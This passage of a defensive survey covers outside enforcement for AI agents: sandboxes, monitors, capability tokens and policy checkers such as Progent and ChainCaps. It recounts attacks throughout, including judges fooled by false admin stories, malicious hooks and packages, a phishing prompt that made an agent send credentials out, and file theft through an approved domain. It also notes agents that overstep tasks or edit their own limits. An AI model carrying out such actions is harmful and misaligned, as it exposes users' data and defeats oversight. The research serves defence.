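In the tests NVIDIA describes, testers sometimes gave an innocent context for a forbidden request, for example by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the system. An agent that accepted this story wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. Testers also moved towards the forbidden request in small steps over a long conversation, or asked agents to install a software package that ran the testers' code during installation. Judges tend to approve such installations because coding agents routinely install packages. NVIDIA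 published no success rates, so its post shows that judges fail under attack but not how often.

When a judge model decides what to block, only the block itself counts as outside enforcement. A judge can still be useful as an extra layer. Claude Code's auto mode uses one that blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. Anthropic recommends running auto mode inside a sandbox rather than using it to replace one.

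Ordinary software can determine what happens when the judge breaks down. Li and colleagues tested the judges in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty message or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action every time. *ClawsBench* (2026) found the opposite default in Gemini CLI, whose model-based safety checker allowed every action if it was disabled or failed to start.

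### The guarantee and its conditions

The case for outside enforcement is a conditional argument. Suppose that:

1. the monitor checks every action before it takes effect;
2. the agent cannot alter the monitor;
3. the monitor applies its policy correctly;
4. the policy forbids everything it ought to forbid.

Then no forbidden action takes effect, whatever the model wants and whatever text it has read.

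The monitor checks an agent's proposed actions in order, lets through each one that the policy allows given the actions already let through, and drops the others. David and colleagues prove the central step, that for any finite sequence of proposed actions, the sequence let through satisfies the policy.

The proof is by induction. Before the agent does anything, the sequence is empty and breaks no rule. Suppose the sequence satisfies *C* so far. If the monitor denies the next proposal, the sequence stays the same. If the monitor allows it, the monitor has already checked that the extended sequence satisfies *C*. Since *P* can be any sequence, the proof needs no assumption about the model, which may be badly trained, deceptive or under an attacker's control.

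The proof is short because the premises already assume most of what it needs. David and colleagues checked the core theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but Lean cannot verify that a real product sends every action to its monitor. The operator has to ensure this, and also that the monitor receives an accurate description of each action. The theorem concerns the policy as written, so the monitor will enforce any mistakes in it. The theorem also doesn't cover messages hidden inside permitted data or in the timing of permitted actions.

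The guarantee also covers only preventing violations, not whether the agent finishes its task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) relates its monitor, FORGE, to older research on which properties a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. These are safety properties, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Never pay a new supplier without approval" is a safety property, but "eventually pay every invoice" is not, because the agent might still pay an outstanding invoice later.

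This protection differs in kind from a low attack success rate. As long as the premises hold, the ten-thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If a premise is false, an attacker who finds the gap may be able to use it every time.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products lets readers test the premises on widely used systems. Willison (2026), the software developer who named prompt injection, praised the account because sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for others to know how far to trust them. Anthropic chose which failures to describe, so the account is better evidence of how containment fails than of how often it does.

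When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the code runs on the company's servers in a container that uses gVisor, software that separates programs from the host's kernel. The files last only for the session, and Claude cannot reach the user's computer. This leaves little for Claude to damage, but also limits what it can do. Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from one another.

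Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. Originally, it could read files but had to ask the user before writing anything, running a command or using the network. Users soon began approving requests with less care, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and can write within its workspace, but it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

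Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. It uses a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. On the user's computer, the agent's code can reach only the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a limited session token that Anthropic can revoke separately. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should keep working even if the agent takes full control of the virtual machine.

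### How the premises fared

In Claude Code, the premise that the monitor checks every action failed before the agent had begun work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three such vulnerabilities. In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it. The project contains a settings file that defines a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a particular moment. Claude Code read these settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran without the developer's consent.

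This attack did not involve a model, so no amount of training would have prevented it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by waiting until after the user accepts to read and run project settings. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), which treats monitored agents mathematically, similarly concludes that the restriction must be in place before the agent first reads untrusted content.

Gaps in coverage can also result from reasonable engineering decisions. Anthropic originally ran Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine, but moved them out because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with other programs on the host. The virtual machine no longer limits what those servers do, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. In 2026, several test environments for agents also turned out to be open to the internet when the people running them had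 thought they were closed.

The premise that the agent cannot alter the monitor is also weaker in some designs than in others. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The agent then obtains an exception without changing the monitor's code. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component outside could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It says the effect on security was minimal, since the code the agent runs is still confined.

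An agent may also be able to edit the settings that define its limits. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files when permission checks were turned off, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode. The tests did not establish whether the programs would adopt the changes. All three programs also loaded a false entry that Li and colleagues had inserted into the saved record of an earlier session, and treated it as a message from the user. One remedy is to make the relevant files read-only. *Harness Engineering* reports that Codex CLI does this for its configuration folders, even when they are inside a folder the agent may write to.

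Anthropic found that the established components of its monitor, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, worked correctly, but the parts it had written itself had flaws. The order of the monitor's steps can also matter. If software checks a path before following a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, a link inside a permitted folder can lead the agent outside it.

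Anthropic advises developers to prefer components that have survived years of attack. The advice is sensible but does not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Anderson wrote that when testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown. Verification is sometimes possible. Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct. Without such a proof, a sandbox user has good reason to trust the monitor but must still assume it is correct.

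The policy can be wrong even if the monitor enforces it correctly. In Cowork, an attacker once uploaded a user's files through a domain that the network policy permitted.

### The phishing exercise

Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise shows why an enforced limit should hold regardless of who requested the action. A colleague's email tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent the stored cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

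These runs all used one prompt, so 96% is not a general success rate for phishing. Still, any defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes can miss instructions that the user supplied. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. Narisetty and colleagues note that systems which label data by its source have the same problem, because text that a user has been tricked into pasting is labelled as trusted.

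Limits on files and network access work without identifying the real author. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, so the agent inside it could still have opened the credentials file, but its attempt to send the contents would have failed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a setting that makes chosen credential files unreadable in the sandbox, which would have stopped the theft a step earlier. Neither protection applies if the command runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code can retry a command there if the user approves, and an employee who believed the email might well have approved.

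After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

Over six months, NVIDIA's testers examined agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. The agents they could exploit usually had some of the same four weaknesses.

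The most common problem was that the wrong people could use the agent. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took instructions from anyone on the company's internal network. A monitor cannot correct this by itself if it treats every request as the employee's. Anderson had already left identifying users out of the reference monitor's role and assumed that another part of the system would do it.

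Many agents also had tools that could run arbitrary code. Removing the shell did not always help, because an agent that can write files may be able to write one that another program later runs, such as the startup file for a user's command line or the file that defines an agent's hooks. In a check on the tool call, this looks like an ordinary file write, and the harmful command runs later in a program that the check does not cover. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system let an agent write only to a folder from which nothing can run.

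If an agent had no limits on outgoing connections, the testers could open a direct link to its machine and work there themselves. Where operators had strictly limited these connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent. This made attacks slower and less reliable, and the testers had to restart sessions when the agent began to refuse.

Finally, many agents could read passwords and access keys in plain text. Programmers often pass such secrets to a program as environment variables, which are settings held in memory. That is reasonable when only the programmer's own code runs there, but an agent with a shell can print them all with one command. Even with network limits in place, the testers got agents to reveal several secrets in the chat by leading them step by step through errors that seemed to involve those secrets. The network policy had blocked other routes out, but secrets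 could still leave through the agent's replies to the user.

NVIDIA concludes that fixed controls outside the model are highly effective when operators configure them properly. It does not say how many agents it tested or compare results with and without each control, and it makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. The individual findings are more persuasive than the overall claim because each describes a specific route that an operator can look for and close. NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets in a separate manager and, when a task requires access, giving the agent a short-lived token that covers only that task.

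## Capabilities: giving an agent only the authority its task needs

NVIDIA advises giving an agent a short-lived token for one task. Such a token resembles a capability, which is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run many programs at once and protect them from each other.

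*Capability-Based Computer Systems*, Levy's 1984 survey, describes a capability as a data structure containing an identifier for one object, such as a file or a printer, and a set of access rights that specify what the holder may do with it. Each program has a list of capabilities and refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list. Only the operating system or the hardware can change the list, because a program that could edit a capability could give itself access to anything. A program can, however, pass a capability to another program or ask the system for a version with fewer rights.

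### Access lists and ambient authority

In Anderson's table of permissions, a capability list is one program's row, and the program holds it. An access-control list is one file's column, and the system stores it with the file. It shows which users may open the file and what each may do with it. Unix and Windows both protect files this way.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two lists behave differently once programs run, although many computer scientists thought them equivalent because they record the same table. Under an access-control list, a program requests a file by name, and the system checks whether the user running the program may open it. The program presents no credential and does not choose which permission to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter.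 In a capability system, a program cannot refer to a file unless it holds the right to use it.

Access-control lists and capability systems also differ in how finely they divide authority. Administrators have to name the parties an access-control list admits, so they use a stable set of names, usually user accounts. Every program a user starts then receives all of that user's permissions. A capability system can give each running program its own list of permissions. Miller and colleagues consider this necessary for least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. They cite Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for this principle.

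An agent that logs in as its user has ambient authority over everything the user can reach. The Project X agent needs to read only a few emails and write to one recipient, but with the user's mailbox password it can read every message and write to anyone.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 essay by Hardy, makes the best-known case against ambient authority. It tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

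1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
2. Staff modified the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
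3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
4. A user who had learned this name gave BILL as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had permission from the user to write the debugging output and from Tymshare to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which permission to use.

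Hardy explains why the obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse to write to all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A check for the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and programmers would have to update it whenever someone added a file. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The company then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

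With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without the right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for writing to it, so the compiler would not need to check anything.

### The agent as a deputy

An agent with its user's full credentials is in the same position as the compiler. The user's login corresponds to the compiler's permission to write in SYSX, and the address in the planted email corresponds to the name BILL. When the agent asks the mail server to send an email to the attacker, the server sends it because the user's login is valid, even though the attacker supplied only the address.

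Common software for building agents leaves this gap open by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call, such as an account number, are allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the audit does not show how many deployed agents are vulnerable. The paper's title uses "capability" loosely to mean access to a tool.

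If Tymshare had given the compiler separate capabilities for its two files, its ordinary code would have used each one for the right purpose every time, but a language model given separate capabilities might still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but doesn't guarantee that a program will avoid it, since a program can still try every capability it holds until one works. An agent with one token for emailing the manager and another for emailing clients could follow an attacker's instruction to use the wrong one. The dependable way to keep an agent from misusing a token is to withhold it.

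### A token that reaches only the manager

In the Project X task, the application can create the token when the user makes the request, before the model reads any email. It looks up the manager's address in the company directory and issues a token that allows one `send_email` call to that address within the next ten minutes. The software around the model keeps the token. The tool it gives the model has no recipient field, so the model supplies only a subject and a body.

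The planted email may still persuade the model to try to send the mailbox's top message to the attacker. The attempt fails because the model has nowhere to put the attacker's address and the software holds no token for that address. This is stricter than removing unneeded tools, which would not help here because the task requires `send_email`.

Like any rule about recipients, the token does not stop an attacker from having the model send the manager a false summary, or one that includes a private message the manager was not supposed to see. A second token that limits `read_emails` to messages about Project X would keep the model from reading most private messages, but neither token controls what the summary says about the project.

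The order of events also matters, because if the model looked up the manager's address after reading the emails, the planted text could influence the lookup and so determine who receives the token. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from the model's output, directly or indirectly.

Modern tokens also lack the protection of early capability systems, in which the operating system stored capabilities apart from ordinary data. An API key, a credential that programs use with online services, is a string of characters, and anyone who copies it can usually use it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) reduces this risk by binding each token to one agent and one session. A gateway checks both before it passes a call to the tool.

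### Authority that can only shrink

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. The usual safeguard is attenuation, the rule that a holder may pass on some or all of its authority but never more.

*AgentCap* states the rule precisely. Suppose a token permits action *a* on resource *r*, for up to *b* calls before time *e*, and its holder may pass it on through at most *d* further steps. A token derived from it, with values *a*′, *r*′, *b*′, *e*′ and *d*′, is valid only if

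*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose a supervising agent has a token to send the manager three emails before 3 p.m., with *d* = 2. It can give a helper a token to send the manager one email before 2.30 p.m., with *d* = 1, but not a token with a different recipient or a deadline after 3 p.m. Because *d* falls with each delegation, the chain must end. When the helper uses its token, the gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original, including whether anyone has revoked it. The condition on *b* applies to each derived token separately, so it does not by itself stop the supervisor from giving each of five helpers a token for three emails. To prevent that, the gateway would have to count the helpers' calls together.

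An owner can withdraw authority even in systems where nobody can take a capability away from its holder. Miller and colleagues describe a method from 1974 in which the owner hands out a capability for a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the real resource. When the owner switches the forwarder off, the capability stops working for the recipient and for anyone who received it from them.

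*DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes many failures of multi-agent systems to "delegation without attenuation", where a subtask receives more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. Even attenuated tokens control only who may perform which action, not where data goes after an agent has legitimately read it.

### Harmless tools in a harmful sequence

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that prepares a summary for company executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of these four tool calls, but together they send confidential salaries to people who should not see them. The researchers call this permission laundering. It can happen without an attacker, because an agent can combine tools this way while trying to do its task. They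 cite a study that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications.

One remedy is to prohibit dangerous combinations of tokens. The policy language in *AgentCap* lets an operator forbid an agent from holding certain tokens in the same session, such as one for reading salaries and one for sending email outside the company. That would prevent the leak, but a similar ban on combining email reading with email sending would make the Project X task impossible.

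ChainCaps attaches the restriction to the data instead. It runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Every piece of data carries a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. Each destination has a scope, so a budget can allow web requests to one address and no others. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates the output's budget as

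*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's output may ever be allowed. The symbol ∩ means that only destinations in every set remain. If the salaries may go only to the user's screen and the industry figures may go to the screen or into an email, the summary may go only to the screen. The proxy lets the agent display the summary and blocks the email.

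Intersecting budgets can remove a destination but never add one, so if the proxy allows a call, its destination must have been in the original budget of every source that contributed data to the call. This is attenuation applied to data, and it holds however many tools the data passes through. An operator can make an exception with a signed, single-use token for one specific request.

The proxy cannot determine which parts of the conversation influenced a given output, so it treats all of them as influences. It keeps one budget for the whole conversation and narrows it with everything the model reads. After reading the salaries, the agent can no longer email even an unrelated note. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks, and resetting the budget between tasks lowered this to 20%.

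Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, and ran each task three times. Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the harmless tasks.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
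| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the rates without ChainCaps describe only older ones. The rates with ChainCaps should depend less on the model, and they do vary much less. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks in which combining tools causes trouble, so neither column is an estimate of how often ordinary agents leak data. They also report that ChainCaps blocked more recorded attacks than the information-flow system by Costa and colleagues, but they tested a simplified imitation of that system that gave each value a single label, so the result is weak evidence about the real one.

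The remaining attacks mostly used routes that the proxy could not monitor. An agent could write restricted data into a script that ran later, or pass data between programs within one shell command. Jiang and colleagues say that stopping these attacks requires enforcement at a lower level, such as the operating system. The guarantee also does not cover hidden channels, tool servers that give false information, or implicit flows, where an action reveals information it does not contain.

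The quality of the policy mattered far more than the choice of model. Someone has to write a manifest for each tool that states what the tool can do and where its data may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests and 90.9% of attacks when people wrote them from a checklist, and it completed every harmless task in both cases. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and completed half of the harmless tasks.

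### The upload through an approved domain

The virtual machine in Claude Cowork had a network proxy that allowed traffic only to approved domains. One of these was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A third party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in a folder that the user had given Cowork access to. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

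Every component worked as Anthropic had designed it. The agent read files it was allowed to read and contacted a server it was allowed to contact. But the policy covered only the server, and the key determined whose account received the data.

Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations. It now considers "capability grant" a more accurate description of each entry, because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. When Anthropic approved its own address, it also approved uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, an operator who approves a code-sharing site so that an agent can download libraries may also have let it publish files there.

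To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's service. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, and rejects any other key. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The proxy also blocks request headers that would let the agent have Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

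The attacker in Hardy's story supplied only a name and relied on the compiler's authority, but the Cowork attacker also supplied the authority, in the form of an API key. Capability researchers had argued about a similar attack since 1984, when Boebert described a program that leaves a capability where a more trusted program will read it. The trusted program can then use that capability to copy secrets to a place the first program can read. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can pass capabilities as ordinary data, which most capability systems prevent. API keys are ordinary data, so they lack this protection. Anthropic's fix restores the separation between capabilities and data for one service by refusing any key that the agent might have found in a file.

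Even a perfect repair of this kind would leave some leaks possible. *DelegateGuard* reports a proof that if a capability monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, it cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a legitimate post on a public website from one containing stolen data. Stopping the leak requires some control over data after the agent has read it.

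### When nobody knows what the agent will need

Hardy's compiler needed the same kinds of file every time it ran, but an agent's needs change with the task. An agent asked to find out why Project X is late may need the calendar, a shared drive or a supplier's website, and the user may not know which in advance. If the developer grants too little authority, the agent can't finish the task, but granting everything it might need brings back ambient authority.

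The agent could ask the user to approve each new permission. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users soon grew careless about such requests and approved about 93% of them. Many of those approvals were probably right, so the figure is not an error rate.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao instead issue a token when the agent makes each call. Their example policy for payments gives the agent a token for one payment within 30 seconds, and only if it already holds a token for checking the account balance. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only in a document the agent has read. The agent must also declare a purpose from a permitted list, but this isn't evidence of good intent because the model supplies the declaration. The operator must decide in advance when each kind of call is acceptable, without having to predict which calls a task will require.

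No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with *AgentCap* on AgentDojo or another benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, and *AgentCap*'s guarantee holds only if the policy is correct. Writing a correct policy was hard even for Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, whose checking tool found a permission in their banking policy that no agent could obtain.

Their system can also penalise an agent for unexpected needs. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After one refusal the score is 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal results to return to 0.8, the minimum for a payment in the example policy. After three refusals without a normal result in between, the system revokes all the agent's tokens. These penalties are useful against an attacker probing for gaps, but an honest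 agent exploring an unfamiliar task may trigger them too.

Broader limits require less foresight, because whoever sets them needs to know only which kinds of damage to rule out, not how the agent will do the work. When Cowork's users choose a folder to share, they name it and grant access to it in one act, much as Hardy proposed for the compiler's output file. Cowork can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. But the agent still has more authority within the shared folder than most tasks need.

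A model can also write a narrow policy for each task, an option Progent supports. Mellafe Zuvic rejects this as circular, because an injection that corrupts the agent's call could also corrupt the policy meant to block that call.

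## Rules for individual tool calls, and who writes them

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules before the tool runs. The rules are precise enough for ordinary software to apply, so most of the difficulty is in choosing them. A person can write the rules, or a model can write them for each task.

### A rule for the Project X email

Each rule starts with `allow` or `forbid`, names a tool, and lists conditions on the tool's arguments. A condition can compare a value with a number or a string, look for it in a list, or match it against a text pattern. One rule for the Project X task would be:

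`allow send_email when { to == "manager@example.com" }`

Suppose the planted email has persuaded the model to request an email to the attacker. Progent handles the call as follows.

1. It collects the rules that name `send_email`.
2. It tries the `forbid` rules first and then the `allow` rules. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the call.
3. The only rule here requires the manager's address, so no rule applies. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.
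4. Instead of a result from the mail server, the agent receives a message explaining why the call failed and telling it to try other tools or arguments.

Progent calls the response to a blocked call a fallback. By default, the fallback returns a message to the agent, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user to decide. A bank, for example, might forbid large payments and set the fallback to ask the user. The default message lets the agent continue with its legitimate task, but the agent may also try another route to the same result, so the default is safe only if the rules block those routes too.

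A condition restricts only the argument it mentions. If `send_email` also has a field for copied recipients, the rule above would let the agent copy the attacker on the email to the manager. The rule's writer therefore has to know every argument that can cause harm.

### Changing the rules during a task

The Project X request mentions "my manager" without giving an address, so a policy written from the request alone cannot contain the rule above. With Progent, a model can write the first policy and revise it as the agent gets more information. The first policy might allow a directory lookup and an email to any recipient. Once the directory has returned the manager's address, the model can restrict `send_email` to that address.

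After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the call could have produced information that matters for the policy. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Progent then compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A call belongs to this set if it meets the conditions of at least one `allow` rule and of no `forbid` rule. The solver checks whether

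*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy *P*′ allows no call that the old one would have blocked. If this holds, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same.

This guarantee concerns the size of the set, but a smaller set can still be wrong. If the first policy allows any recipient, the planted email might lead the model to restrict `send_email` to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept that as a narrowing. The attacker would gain no new permissions, but Progent would block the email to the manager.

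### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore had no effect on the results, and the 1.0% is weak evidence about how well monotonic confinement works. It mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies even after reading AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

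Other settings help show what each part contributes. When the policy was written from the request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Automatic updates lowered this to 1.0%, presumably because many of them tightened the rules. Refusing every expansion lowered it slightly further, and having a person review the first policy and each expansion lowered it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not often have been asked to approve one.

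GPT-4o and the other models in the evaluation are now old. Even without a defence, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. Better training and outside rules can evidently work together, although these results also come from fixed attacks.

### Rules written by people

Developers know what their tools can do but not what each user will ask for. An agent summarising unread emails doesn't need to send any, but the same agent needs `send_email` when a user asks it to update a colleague. A single policy for both tasks will either allow sending when the agent only needs to read, or block it when the user has asked for it.

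Developers can still write rules that should hold for every task. Progent calls these generic policies and applies them before any task-specific policy. A model cannot allow a tool call that a generic rule forbids or block one that a generic rule allows, so a careless `allow` rule affects every task. In the AgentDojo test, the generic policy allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information.

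Hand-written rules can outperform model-written ones when the danger is known. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues reduced attack success to zero by writing the rules themselves, using information the model did not have about which tools to trust.

Current industry advice also favours explicit permissions. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies running or building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they consider default-deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for agent security. Default-deny means blocking any call that no rule allows, as Progent does. They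 suggest using two existing policy systems, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, to apply such rules at scale.

Under the guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post about the same guidance, adds that each agent should have its own identity and temporary, limited credentials. An AWS gateway for agents blocks every tool call routed through it unless a rule written in Cedar allows it.

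Help Net Security argues that default-deny keeps working when a model misbehaves or an attacker has poisoned its prompt. It also works from the first day, whereas the guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning software to detect unusual behaviour. These reasons are sound, but the guidance is expert advice, one of the experts works for a company that sells such a gateway, and the coverage gives no measurements. Default-deny also applies only to calls that no rule covers, so the `allow` rules can still be wrong.

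Users could in principle write the rules, since they know their own tasks better than developers do. But few users will write a condition for every argument of every tool, and Claude Code's users soon grew careless even about approving single requests. Having a model write the rules is attractive mainly because neither users nor developers then have to.

### Rules written by a model

When a user gives an agent a task, Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) has a model write a policy for that task using only trusted context. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, explain that Conseca divides the agent into a planner, which proposes actions, and an executor, which carries them out. Ordinary software checks each proposed action against the policy.

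The model that writes the policy does not read the planted Project X email, though the planner may. This answers much of Mellafe Zuvic's objection that a model-written policy is circular. Villa and colleagues still see a paradox in using one language model to protect another, since both are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. That is a serious problem only if the attacker's text can reach the model that writes the policy.

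An attacker's text can sometimes reach the policy-writing model. If a user is tricked into pasting a malicious prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the model receives the attacker's text as a trusted request. The text can also arrive in a tool's description. Progent gives the policy-writing model a list of the available tools and treats that list as trusted, but an outside developer may have written some of the descriptions.

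Villa and colleagues also object that, even if the policy writer is not fooled, a planner under an attacker's control could predict what the policy will allow and divide a harmful goal into steps that each look acceptable. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it would miss the combined effect.

Progent's automatic mode is also weak because the model has to read untrusted results to update the policy. Suppose the planted email says that company rules require a copy of every project summary to go to an archive, and gives the attacker's address. If the model treats this as a real rule, it will propose allowing `send_email` to that address. A genuine email asking for a colleague to receive a copy would lead to the same kind of proposal. The solver can detect that both proposals would expand what the policy allows, but it can't determine which one serves the user.

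Whoever approves expansions to the policy must then decide. Approving them all automatically adds the attacker's address to the policy, while refusing them all keeps the address out but also blocks any permission that the user's task turns out to need. A human reviewer can distinguish the two cases, but may be persuaded by the same story that fooled the model. An attacker can't use persuasion to stop the software from applying the rules, but may be able to change the rules by persuading the model that writes them.

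Villa and colleagues recommend that a separate model, isolated from the agent's main model, evaluate updates. They do not discuss the solver, which already prevents silent expansions. A second model might catch more bad proposals, but it would need some account of the email that introduced a new recipient to judge whether that recipient is justified.

### An attack on the policy writer

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested whether an attacker could exploit this weakness. They ran Progent on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step in the user's task, so that the policy writer would allow it. They used eight user tasks from each of three workplaces, paired each task with every injected goal,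 and repeated the whole test three times.

| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
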